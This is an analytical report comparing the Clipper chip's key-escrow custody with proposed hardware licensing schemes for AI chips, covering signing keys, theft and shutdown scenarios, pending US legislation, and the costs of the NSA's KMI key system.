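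The immediate cause of the Clipper chip was a device AT&T announced in 1992, which plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the federal encryption standard of the time. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011), the government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T recalled the first model and put Clipper in the next one. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number at more than $1,000 each. The idea behind Clipper was older than AT&T's device. NIST (1994), in written answers to a Senate subcommittee, dated the concept to about five years earlier.

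The programme's technical basis was a federal standard, FIPS 185, which the Secretary of Commerce approved in February 1994. It covered sensitive but unclassified calls, faxes and data sent over telephone lines. Its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

### The access field

Each chip contained an encryption algorithm called Skipjack, which the NSA kept secret. After manufacture, a contractor programmed three values into the chip: a serial number, a key unique to that chip, and a "family key" that was the same in every chip.

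When two people with Clipper phones start a secure call, the phones agree on a session key that encrypts only that call. Each chip then builds a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. It encrypts the 80-bit session key under its own unique key, adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypts the whole field under the family key. The phone sends the field before the encrypted speech. The receiving chip won't decrypt anything until it has checked a field and accepted it as valid.

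An investigator who has tapped the line uses the family key to decrypt the outer layer and read the chip's serial number. The investigator can then use that chip's unique key to recover the session key and listen to the call. Both phones use the same session key, so the unique key from either chip is enough to decrypt both sides of the call.

No agency was supposed to hold a whole unique key, so NIST held one component of each key and a computing division of the Treasury held the other. Each 80-bit key was the exclusive-or of its two components, meaning that a bit of the key was 0 where the components matched and 1 where they differed. In a four-bit example, the components 0110 and 1011 give the key 1101. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because any of the 16 possible keys could result, depending on the other component.

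### Programming the chips

*Key Escrowing Today*, published in September 1994, is the fullest account of the custody rules. It was written by two insiders, Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University professor who reviewed the escrow programme for the government, and Miles Smid, who managed it at NIST. The paper describes the safeguards in detail but does not assess how well they would work.

A contractor programmed the chips in batches, in a room built to the government's strictest standard of physical security. At least one escrow officer from each of the two agencies had to be there, along with a facility representative who ran the equipment. The officers could watch but not program the chips. If one of them had to step out, everyone had to leave, and officers from both agencies had to unlock the door again.

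Before each session, each agency generated two random values on its own computer and sealed them in numbered, tamper-evident packages. The officers carried these to the facility and loaded the values into a workstation, then typed arbitrary characters to add randomness. The workstation produced a unique key and two components for each chip. It encrypted the components under a key made from both agencies' values, so neither agency could read even its own component. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour. At that rate, programming a million chips would have taken nearly a year of round-the-clock work, but NIST planned an automated, high-volume system.

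The workstation wrote each agency's components onto four identical floppy disks. Before leaving the facility, the two officers from each agency erased the key data from the workstation and locked its hard disk in a safe. Each officer took two disks back to their agency's offices. Each agency's officers checked each other's packages for tampering, then put two copies in a main store and two in a backup, all in safes with double locks.

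These rules resemble two-person integrity in a COMSEC account, but improve on it because the two people worked for different departments. Key generation, however, was a weak point. FIPS 185 required each agency to generate its component independently, but in the process that Denning and Smid describe, the agencies contributed random values and one workstation calculated the unique key and both components. Someone who had corrupted that workstation could have copied every key before it was split and the components were locked in safes. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), which answers public comments on the standard, concedes that two-party control was not among the chip's original design criteria. NIST relied on administrative rules instead and suggested that later chips might improve on this.

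### Releasing a key

To get a chip's unique key, an investigating agency had to send both escrow agencies a certification. It had to identify the agency and the people responsible, the legal authority for the wiretap and its end date, and include the serial numbers of the target's chip and the decrypting machine. A government attorney also had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. The escrow agencies then had to release their key components. The courts were expected to judge whether the wiretap was justified, so the escrow agencies were not. A false certification would have had to fool both agencies, but they would have seen much the same paperwork.

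Two officers from each agency then carried disks to the monitoring site. They checked the decrypting machine's serial number against the certification, loaded the components and typed in the date the authority expired. The machine combined the components internally without displaying the key. When the surveillance ended, an investigator had to order the machine to erase the key, and each escrow agency received an authenticated confirmation. If no confirmation arrived in time, the agencies would alert the Justice Department. Denning and Smid expected a later version to erase keys automatically and to give investigators access within two hours of a valid request.

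Erasing copies of a chip's unique key mattered because the key lasted as long as the chip. Anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every call on that phone, including old recordings. COMSEC accounts supersede their keys for this reason, but a Clipper chip's key could not be changed. According to NIST, a chip that could accept a new key would let its owner replace the escrowed one and shut investigators out. NIST did not regard a lawful release as a compromise, but an owner who did could buy new hardware.

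### What Blaze found

In 1994, the NSA lent Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a computer card with a more advanced chip that had the same escrow feature, and agreed to let him publish whatever he learned. He found that the check on the access field was too weak. With some effort, a user could get a chip to accept a field that looked valid but was useless to investigators, and still use Skipjack's encryption. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

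NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, fairly pointed out that the flaw didn't expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers and that exploiting it was too slow to be practical for live telephone conversations. NIST added that the designers had known a determined user could nullify the access feature, and had accepted this. Anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap could more easily buy a different product or encrypt a message before it reached the chip. Denning and Smid wrote that production versions of the card would include countermeasures.

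NIST's defence was reasonable for a voluntary phone standard, but in making it NIST conceded the more general point. The agencies could guard their components perfectly and still be unable to decrypt a call, because access also depended on a chip held by someone who might not cooperate. The receiving chip could check that a field had the right form, but not that it would be useful to an investigator. A designer who relies on a chip to enforce rules against its owner therefore needs to know exactly what the chip can verify.

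Clipper also depended on every chip keeping the same secrets. Anyone who extracted the Skipjack algorithm, the family key and the method of building the access field could have made devices that worked with Clipper phones but had no escrow. NIST cited estimates that the chip would withstand one to four years of work by a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered, reported a wider range of opinions, from people who thought bright graduate students could extract the secrets to people who thought it would cost $30 million to $50 million.

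### Objections and replies

NIST received comments on the proposed standard from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry and individual comments opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the totals partly reflect its organising. Business and civil liberties groups also worked together. *Key Escrow* (Diffie 1994) is Senate testimony given on behalf of more than 50 computer, communications and public-interest organisations.

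The most common complaint was that NIST had asked for comments before saying who would hold the keys or how. A member of its own advisory board called the notice "content-free". NIST replied that escrow procedures were separate from the technical standard. That was a weak answer, since NIST wrote in the same document that the encryption would protect people only if the key components were kept under strict security.

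Of the 276 individuals, 200 feared that a voluntary standard was a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST's deputy director, Raymond Kammer, denied in his 1994 Senate testimony (*Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*) that the administration wanted such a law, but he listed a ban on unauthorised cryptography among the four options that officials had discussed. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a later history of the policy by Jarvis and Martin, a classified FBI report had argued for prohibition in 1992. The fear was therefore reasonable, although no ban was enacted.

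Many people distrusted Skipjack because it was secret and the NSA had designed it. The government replied that publishing the algorithm would let anyone build it into products without escrow. The government invited five outside cryptographers, including Denning, to examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it. Their review was real evidence about the design, but buyers still could not independently confirm that the chip in their phone contained the algorithm they had reviewed.

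Some commenters doubted that criminals would use a phone the government had announced it could tap. NIST answered that the administration wanted to make escrowed encryption widespread and affordable. The plan therefore depended on Clipper becoming so common that criminals would use it out of convenience.

#### Foreign buyers

American companies expected foreign customers to refuse equipment whose keys the US government held. NIST partly agreed. It thought a few governments with little technical capacity might accept American eavesdropping in exchange for protection from their neighbours, but it didn't expect them to be a major market. It was more hopeful about private buyers such as pay-television companies, which need to keep out viewers who haven't paid and probably don't care whether the US government can decrypt their broadcasts. As an incentive, the administration let manufacturers export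 escrowed products to most customers after one review, while it kept tighter controls on other strong encryption.

Foreign governments disagreed about the wider escrow policy. France supported the American position in OECD talks, as Britain did at first. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds, Jarvis and Martin report, and the European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper began, later suggested to them that the government might have satisfied foreign buyers by, for example, holding Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under Turkish courts. Nobody in industry wanted to try this, and Baker admitted that the NSA had no credibility in judging markets.

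### The cost estimates and the sales

In February 1994, NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to establish and $16 million a year to operate. Set-up and five years of operation would have cost about $94 million, not adjusted for inflation. NIST published no breakdown and didn't say how many chips it had assumed.

These were forecasts, and early spending was far lower. NIST told the Senate it had spent about $268,000 in fiscal 1994 through April. In fiscal 1993 it had used about four years of professional staff time and $10,000 in travel. The NSA reported its spending separately, and NIST said nobody could estimate the cost of developing Skipjack, which had grown out of years of classified work. Neither NIST document can show what the government eventually spent.

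AT&T was the only company to bring a full Clipper product to market. According to the National Research Council, the company had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices by early 1996, but only two of the four models contained the chip. Simson Garfinkel reported in a 1995 *Wired* review that the price was $1,295 and that most customers were federal, state and local governments. Most of the units the federal government bought stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's note *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

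Even if all 15,000 devices had contained Clipper chips, NIST's estimate of $16 million a year for escrow would have come to about $1,070 per device, roughly what the government paid for the device itself. The NSA also sought 750,000 Fortezza cards, which plugged into computers and used the same two escrow agencies, for the Defense Department's message system. If the annual cost had stayed the same, spreading it over that many cards would have reduced it to about $21 each.

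### Custody failures and policy failures

None of these accounts reports that anyone stole or misused an escrowed key. This is only weak evidence that the custody system worked, because it had hardly been used. When Denning and Smid published their description, the agencies had not released a single operational component. Nobody knew how well the procedure would handle hundreds of requests a year, or a false certification from a trusted official.

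The known custody faults were in the design. The whole key existed briefly in one workstation, no one could replace it after a release, and the system at first relied on the investigator to erase it. The two escrow agencies were also less independent than they looked, since both answered to the president. The attorney general chose them and wrote the release procedures, and the Justice Department audited the releases. The department and the FBI, which is part of it, each held half of the family key. Splitting keys this way protects well against a burglar or a corrupt employee, but much less against a government that decides to break its own rules, which many critics feared.

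Better custody could have fixed some of these problems, and officials looked for other key holders. By June 1994, a White House working group was considering organisations outside the cabinet departments. In July 1996, the administration proposed that trusted private companies hold the keys.

But Clipper offered little to its intended buyers. The access feature served investigators, and customers who wanted strong encryption could get it without escrow. Blaze thinks the programme would have failed even with a sound access field, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required a special chip. He also considers a growing database of keys an irresistible target, and choosing different escrow agencies would not solve that problem. Requiring people to use Clipper might have solved the sales problem, but the administration had ruled that out.

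Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive factor was industry's argument that American companies would lose their foreign markets because of escrow. They interviewed officials and opponents in 2021, but only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part, and many had reputations to defend. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, instead gave most weight to court rulings against the export controls on encryption. Those rulings began in 1996, after the phones had already sold poorly, so they can help explain why the wider escrow policy ended but not why the chip found few buyers.

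In October 1996, the administration tried again to win over manufacturers. It offered to let them export somewhat stronger encryption for two years if they committed to building products with recoverable keys. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to develop such products, but by the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998.

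## The keys that AI chip licensing would need

AI chip licensing does not yet have anything comparable to the detailed rules that the Clipper programme eventually had for guarding its escrowed keys. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, which describe the circuits in some detail but include much less about who would hold the signing keys, or how.

### How a licence works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the basic licensing exchange. A circuit in the chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner sends it to the licence issuer. If the issuer approves the request, it signs and returns a licence for that nonce. The circuit checks the signature with a built-in public key, confirms that the nonce matches the one it generated, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation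 it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. Some other designs also use a permanent identity number for each chip.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. Petrie's example has a million chips, each with 1,000 such circuits, and each circuit receives two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences (the paper prints a figure ten times higher, which doesn't match its inputs). With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches one already used is about 1 in 10²⁶.

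A chip needs regular permission to keep running because its owner controls what reaches it and could block an order to stop. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

Designers still have to choose what to count and what happens when the count runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options, based on an August 2024 workshop. A chip could count hours, energy, clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. An unlicensed chip could shut down or keep working slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, under which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal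 performance. Intel already uses the idea commercially, selling customers licences that unlock features of their processors.

### The designs compared

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the oldest of the detailed designs. It proposed a firmware update, perhaps within a year, that would add licence checks to chips customers already owned. A licence would contain the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

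In this design, the chip stores the highest licence number it has used and accepts only a higher one, so it normally needs no nonce. An owner can therefore load several licences in advance and run the chip without a network connection, which is why people call the method offline licensing. But the chip needs memory that its owner can't rewrite, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of that memory. If a chip had 100 spare bits and permanently used one for each licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. For chips without such memory, Petrie suggested a random request like the nonce.

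Firmware alone gives little protection against someone who attacks the chip physically. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which checks its own licences and controls a small but essential piece of logic. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks that budget looks tight once designers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

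The flexible design adds a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data going in and out passes through this processor, whose firmware can enforce rules about how the owner uses the chip. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a minimum number acting together). The processor would block the chip unless it received new firmware regularly, for example every three months. The rules could also require operating licences, perhaps only for very large training runs.

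Petrie is an author of all these designs and of the survey, so when they agree on a point, that isn't independent confirmation.

### The keys and their holders

The designs use up to three kinds of key pair. The table shows who or what would hold the private half of each.

| Key | Purpose | Firmware-based licensing | Embedded off-switches | Flexible guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Makes the chip accept new firmware | The chip's manufacturer | The security blocks don't need one | Anyone from the owner to a group of states |
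| Licence signing key | Lets the chip run for a limited amount of use | One or more regulators | A regulator or a group of countries | One or more governments, if the rules require licences |
| Per-chip identity key | Proves which chip sent a message | Each chip, if regulators want proof of its firmware version and licence use | Not needed in the main design | Each guarantee processor |

#### Firmware keys

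In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer's signature protects from alteration. The manufacturer could therefore replace the regulator's key, or sign firmware that ignores licences. Anyone who stole the firmware signing key could do the same. Petrie also warns that someone could get an employee to introduce a back door, which the manufacturer might then sign without noticing.

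The international version of the flexible design gives this power to states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, would all have to sign each update. The factory would install their public keys during assembly. The paper's most specific suggestion on custody is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor too. That processor would put a serial number on everything it signed, so an approver could not secretly sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

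#### Licence keys

In a 2024 paper, Petrie doesn't say who the regulator would be, but suggests that it should not be a chip manufacturer, which might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver the licences from their existing servers. To protect against theft, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds.

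Petrie's 2025 off-switch paper adds more practical advice, in two rows of a table. It recommends hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it internally), controlled access to the sites, encrypted backups in several places, and different keys for different batches of chips. It has no rules for inventories, audits, staff changes or suspected compromises, which take up much of the Navy's manual for a COMSEC account. O'Gara and colleagues treat how to issue licences as mainly a policy question.

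The off-switch design also has another custody problem. In case someone breaks the public-key algorithm, Petrie would add some blocks that each share a secret 256-bit key with the issuer, which the main design doesn't require. If 10 million chips had 1,000 such blocks each, the issuer would have to guard 10 billion secret keys. They would take up 320 gigabytes, so a thief could carry them all out on a memory card.

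#### Identity keys

A chip can use its private key to prove roughly where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the owner can add delay or the network may be busy. Measuring the delay from several servers can narrow down the area.

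An owner who extracts a chip's identity key can put it in another device, leave that device in a permitted country and take the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks. But each stolen identity key compromises only one chip, while a stolen licence key could affect millions.

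Someone also has to keep the list of genuine chips and their public keys. The list isn't secret, but an insider who added a false entry could make an ordinary computer pass as an AI chip. Benign fill has the same weakness.

### Whether the key holder governs

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) argues that whoever holds the licence signing key is the governing authority. In the paper's proposal, people affected by an AI agent would put up money for or against letting it continue, and a formula would give more weight to the number of supporters than to their wealth. If support was high enough and the agent was within certified safety limits, it would get a signed licence for a fixed amount of computing.

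The chip can check the signature on that licence but not whether anyone voted, so the key holder can keep the chip running by signing a licence that was voted down, or stop it by refusing to sign one that was approved. Chandra and colleagues therefore call custody of the key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". They mention a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent as possible holders, but don't choose one.

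Their argument is right about the signature, but the holder of the licence key doesn't always have the highest authority. In the 2024 design, the manufacturer can overrule the regulator by changing the firmware. In the flexible design, the approvers who sign firmware can change the rules for licences. The argument applies best to the embedded off-switches, in which the public key is a permanent part of the circuit, so nobody can take authority away from the holder of the matching private key while the chips remain in use. A court or government might still order the holder to sign, but the order would work only if the holder obeyed or someone seized the private key.

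### How often each key signs

If 10 million chips each needed a new licence every 30 days, a signing service would have to produce about 3.9 signatures a second (10,000,000 ÷ 2,592,000). A single modest computer could handle that, but if people spent one minute reviewing each of the roughly 333,000 daily requests, the service would need almost 700 reviewers working eight-hour days. So in practice, officials would approve owners and set rules, and software would turn those decisions into signatures. The key would have to be available to that software day and night.

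Shorter licences let the issuer cut off a chip sooner but require it to sign more often. Renewing the same chips daily would require 116 signatures a second.

The embedded design requires far more signatures because each block needs its own licence. Renewing licences monthly for 10 million chips would take about 3,900 signatures a second with 1,000 blocks per chip, or about 39,000 with 10,000 blocks. Petrie's example of a million chips with two licences per block per day requires about 23,000 a second. An issuer could reduce the load by signing many nonces together, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its nonce was in the batch.

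Demand for licences can also jump suddenly above the average. An embedded block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so every chip in a data centre would need new licences after a power cut. If the data centre had 1% of all the chips, a service that could handle only the average load would take 1% of 30 days, or 7.2 hours, to get them running again, and could serve no one else in that time. The 2024 design handles power cuts better because a chip loses the rest of its current licence but can start on a stored one.

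Firmware signing is a much smaller job because one signature covers every chip of the same model. Ten models with quarterly updates would need 200 signatures a year if five approvers sign each update. That leaves time for signing ceremonies, which are planned meetings where several custodians take the key out of secure storage, check that the firmware is the version reviewers approved, and sign it in front of witnesses. The key can stay offline between meetings. A delay of a day or two does little harm unless the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using or the current firmware is about to expire.

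So the firmware key can be much better protected than the licence key, which an intruder could misuse at any time by taking over the computer that requests signatures.

### If someone steals the licence key

An employee of the licensing authority could copy the key and sell it to a group with 20,000 smuggled chips. The authority's records would still account for every key, as the Navy's did while Walker was photographing key lists.

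Under the 2024 design, the group can read its chips' identity numbers and sign its own licences. Petrie has the chip reject an unreasonable allowance but gives a negative number as the only example. Without a firm upper limit, one forged licence for 2.4 × 10¹⁷ cycles would let a chip run continuously for five years. The chips don't have to contact the authority, so the authority might not discover the forgery for years.

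When the authority discovers the theft, it can create a new key pair and ask the manufacturer to put the new public key in a firmware update. Honest owners will install the update, but smugglers won't, and their old firmware will continue to accept forged licences. Honest owners will also have to replace all their licences, because their updated chips will reject those signed with the old key. To relicense 10 million chips in one day, the authority would need to sign 30 times as fast as usual.

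The embedded design is worse in one respect, because the authority can't change the public key in a finished chip. If someone steals the matching private key, every chip with that public key will accept forged licenses for as long as the chip works. Using separate keys for different batches limits the damage. If 10 million chips were divided equally among 100 keys, one stolen key would expose 100,000 chips. But the keys would also need separate custody, or one employee might be able to copy all 100.

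Nonces do help if the intruder can use the signing machine for only an hour and can't copy the key. Under the 2024 design, the intruder might sign years of future licences with rising numbers in that hour. With nonces, the intruder can sign only for requests that blocks have already generated, and any allowance gained this way disappears when the chips lose power.

Flexible guarantees offer the best recovery from a stolen key. If the firmware contained the licence public key, the approvers could replace that key in the next update. The smugglers would have to install the update or lose the use of their chips when the old version expired, so with three-month updates the stolen key would be useful for three months at most. This works only if the chip has a clock that the smugglers can't stop and the firmware keys are safe.

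### If the authority stops signing

The opposite failure, in which licensed chips stop working, can happen without a theft. Suppose the authority stops renewing licences on 1 June because of a political dispute. If the 10 million chips' 30-day licences expire evenly through the month, about 333,000 chips stop each day until all of them have stopped at the end of June.

Under the 2024 design, some owners could run their chips for longer because they had saved up licences. Petrie regards this saving as a way to evade control. The proposed remedy is for regulators to demand proof that an owner has used old licences before they issue more. That would make the off switch more effective, but it would also remove the owner's protection against an authority that abuses the switch. Owners of chips with embedded blocks would be more exposed, because a power cut in June would stop their chips immediately.

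Losing the licence key would have the same effect, except that negotiation could not end it. With the 2024 design, the manufacturer could issue firmware that trusts a new key, but with the embedded design, the chips would never work again if every copy of the key were lost, so Petrie wants backups in several places. In case communications fail, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a last resort.

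Aarne and Petrie also consider a state that secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips, then deliberately refuses to approve any firmware update. When the current version expired, its rivals' chips would stop working while its own continued. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let one approver, or a majority, extend the life of the current firmware.

If one signature is enough for an extension, no single state can shut everything down. But a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the older, looser firmware for some of its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, any two can demand concessions from the third by threatening to withhold their signatures. Aarne and Petrie also mention the argument that a veto might be desirable, since advanced AI could affect everyone. They suggest that a veto might be more acceptable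 if it applied only to chips for AI research, not those that run existing systems.

Another possibility is a baseline ruleset that lets a chip that has lost its permission still do small or previously approved jobs, so its owner could keep essential services running during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie expect such a ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions.

Governments could also share the power to issue licences. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough, all five must refuse before a chip stops, but a thief needs only one of their keys. If each government has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. Requiring all five signatures would make theft much harder but give every government a veto. The governments might also want proof that nobody has secretly issued a licence, which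 Petrie and colleagues admit is harder than proving that someone has.

### What exists in December 2026

Manufacturers already hold firmware signing keys for AI chips. Petrie quotes Nvidia's documentation, which says that one version of the H100 checks its firmware before the chip starts, blocks older firmware and can revoke keys. These features protect customers from tampered firmware, but a licensing scheme could build on them.

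No public evidence shows that any government holds an operational key for licensing AI chips. In April 2026, Ansari classified embedded off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rated remote disablement even lower on political grounds, because many states would not accept foreign control over their computers. Splitting control cryptographically among several parties was also still speculative.

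The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US bill about finding smuggled chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. It had not become law by 18 November, when Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress was expected to publish the final text in December.

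The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the committee's text in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and objects to the long deadline. Rehman also points out that the text calls for periodic inspections but not surprise ones, so smugglers might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

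Commerce could choose among several methods, including inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

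None of these methods needs a licence signing key. Inspections and company statements need no keys in the chip, and location signals need only identity keys. If Commerce chose location signals, someone would have to keep a reliable list of the chips' public keys. A chip that failed a check could still keep working unless another rule required it to stop.

A government that wanted licensing in hardware would probably have to wait several years. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. If the work began now, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

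## What state-grade key custody costs

No government has published a budget for holding AI chip keys. The closest public figure is for KMI Increment 2, the version of the NSA's key system now in service. In a 2016 report, the Department of Defense estimated that the programme would cost $702.7 million over its whole life, with $539.3 million for development and $163.4 million for operation and support. The estimate leaves out much of what the armed services pay to keep keys safe.

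### Two kinds of dollar

The department gave its estimate in two forms, shown here in millions of dollars.

| | 2012 estimate, then-year dollars | 2016 estimate, then-year dollars | 2012 estimate, 2005 dollars | 2016 estimate, 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 529.3 | 539.3 | 459.2 | 467.1 |
| Operation and support | 149.9 | 163.4 | 115.6 | 118.7 |
| Total | 679.2 | 702.7 | 574.8 | 585.8 |

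Then-year dollars include inflation because they reflect the prices expected in the year of each payment, according to GAO's *DOD Major Automated Information Systems* (2017), a review by Congress's auditors. The 2005 dollars exclude it. If a job would have cost $10 million in 2005 and prices rose 20% by 2015, the same job done in 2015 counts as $12 million in then-year dollars and $10 million in 2005 dollars.

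The then-year total mixes payments from many years, so no single inflation factor can convert it to 2026 prices. The 2005 figure of $585.8 million is easier to convert. The GDP deflator, a price index for the whole US economy, was about 81.5 in 2005 (with 2017 as 100). It was 131.783 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Multiplying the 2005 figure by 131.783/81.5 gives about $950 million in early 2026 prices. That may be too low, since the pay of engineers with security clearances could easily have risen faster than general prices.

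### Why the overrun looks small

The 2016 estimate was 3.5% above the "original" one in then-year dollars and 1.9% above it in 2005 dollars. That original estimate dates from 31 October 2012, more than five years after the Pentagon approved KMI for development. After KMI's overrun in January 2012, a restructuring added $49 million and 12 months, and the department then measured KMI against the new plan.

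If the October estimate included the whole $49 million, the rest of the plan came to about $630 million, and the 2016 figure was 11.5% higher than that. Growth since 2007 could be larger, but the department's report has no figure for that year.

GAO uses a stricter method and compares each programme with its first baseline, which the Pentagon normally sets when development begins. In 2017 it reviewed 18 of the department's large computer programmes this way, but not KMI. Costs had changed in 16 of them, ranging from a 39% fall to a 469% rise. The 11 programmes that reported increases had grown by an average of $457.2 million. KMI may have done better than most of these programmes, but its 3.5% isn't comparable with GAO's percentages.

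The government also carried most of the risk by reimbursing KMI's developers for their costs. It used this type of contract because the work was so complex that the Department of Defense thought it "impossible to precisely estimate" the price. A custodian that needed purpose-built signing equipment might have to accept similar terms.

The 2016 figure also excludes any costs from a later delay. It was based on KMI getting its full deployment decision in February 2018, but the NSA didn't give that approval until November 2019, 21 months later. Nobody has published what the delay cost.

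### What the figure leaves out

The estimate covers only one increment of KMI. It excludes EKMS, the system KMI was replacing, and Increment 3, which didn't begin development until 2021. Congress repealed the law requiring these annual cost reports, effective 30 September 2017, which may be why Increment 3 has no comparable public table.

Delay in KMI, the new system, also raises the cost of EKMS, the old one. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) forecast that the service would need only $0.9 million for EKMS development in fiscal 2010. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) shows that it spent $3.5 million that year, a small sum but nearly four times the forecast, and was still upgrading the software because KMI couldn't yet support its users.

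KMI's budget lines for procurement and military construction are both zero, even though the system needed client nodes at accounts all over the world and buildings to house its core nodes. The services bought much of the equipment from their own budgets, and the NSA already had secure sites. A new custodian without these resources would have to pay for both the equipment and the sites.

The largest omission is probably labour. If each of the 549 accounts on KMI by October 2016 needed one full-time person's work, at an assumed $150,000 a year including benefits, labour would cost about $82 million a year and exceed the entire $702.7 million in under nine years. The staffing assumption is crude, since a small ship may need less than one person's time and a big base several people's. The estimate also excludes security clearances and the radio operators who handle keys as part of another job.

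### What the Army and Air Force spent

Service budgets give a better idea of the equipment costs, but the documents overlap. Each covers seven years, and the later years are only plans. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) covers fiscal 2016 to 2022, and the 2019 edition covers fiscal 2018 to 2024. Adding the two would count five years of procurement twice, an error of more than $300 million.

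Each year's figures in the table come from the newest document that covers that year. The Air Force figures for fiscal 2010 to 2013 come from the 2011 document, and those for later years come from the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015). Amounts are in millions of then-year dollars, and rounding affects some totals.

| Budget lines | Development | Procurement | Total |
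|---|---|---|---|
| Army KMI, fiscal 2016–24 | 60.7 | 659.1 | 719.8 |
| Air Force KMI, fiscal 2010–20 (procurement from 2014) | 95.0 | 61.9 | 156.9 |
| Air Force EKMS, fiscal 2010–20 (procurement from 2014) | 16.9 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
| Total | 172.7 | 734.3 | 907.0 |

The Army alone planned to spend more on its part of KMI in nine years than the NSA's programme was supposed to cost over its whole life. The money was for client nodes, network planning software and a new generation of fill devices. These served about 1.5 million pieces of encryption equipment, so the planned spending came to roughly $480 per piece.

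About $504 million of the Army's total consists of requests and projections for fiscal 2020 to 2024, and such projections change a lot. In 2017 the Army planned to spend $59.9 million on KMI procurement in fiscal 2019. By 2019 that figure had fallen to $35.7 million, but the Army had raised its plan for fiscal 2020 from $65.8 million to $88.4 million.

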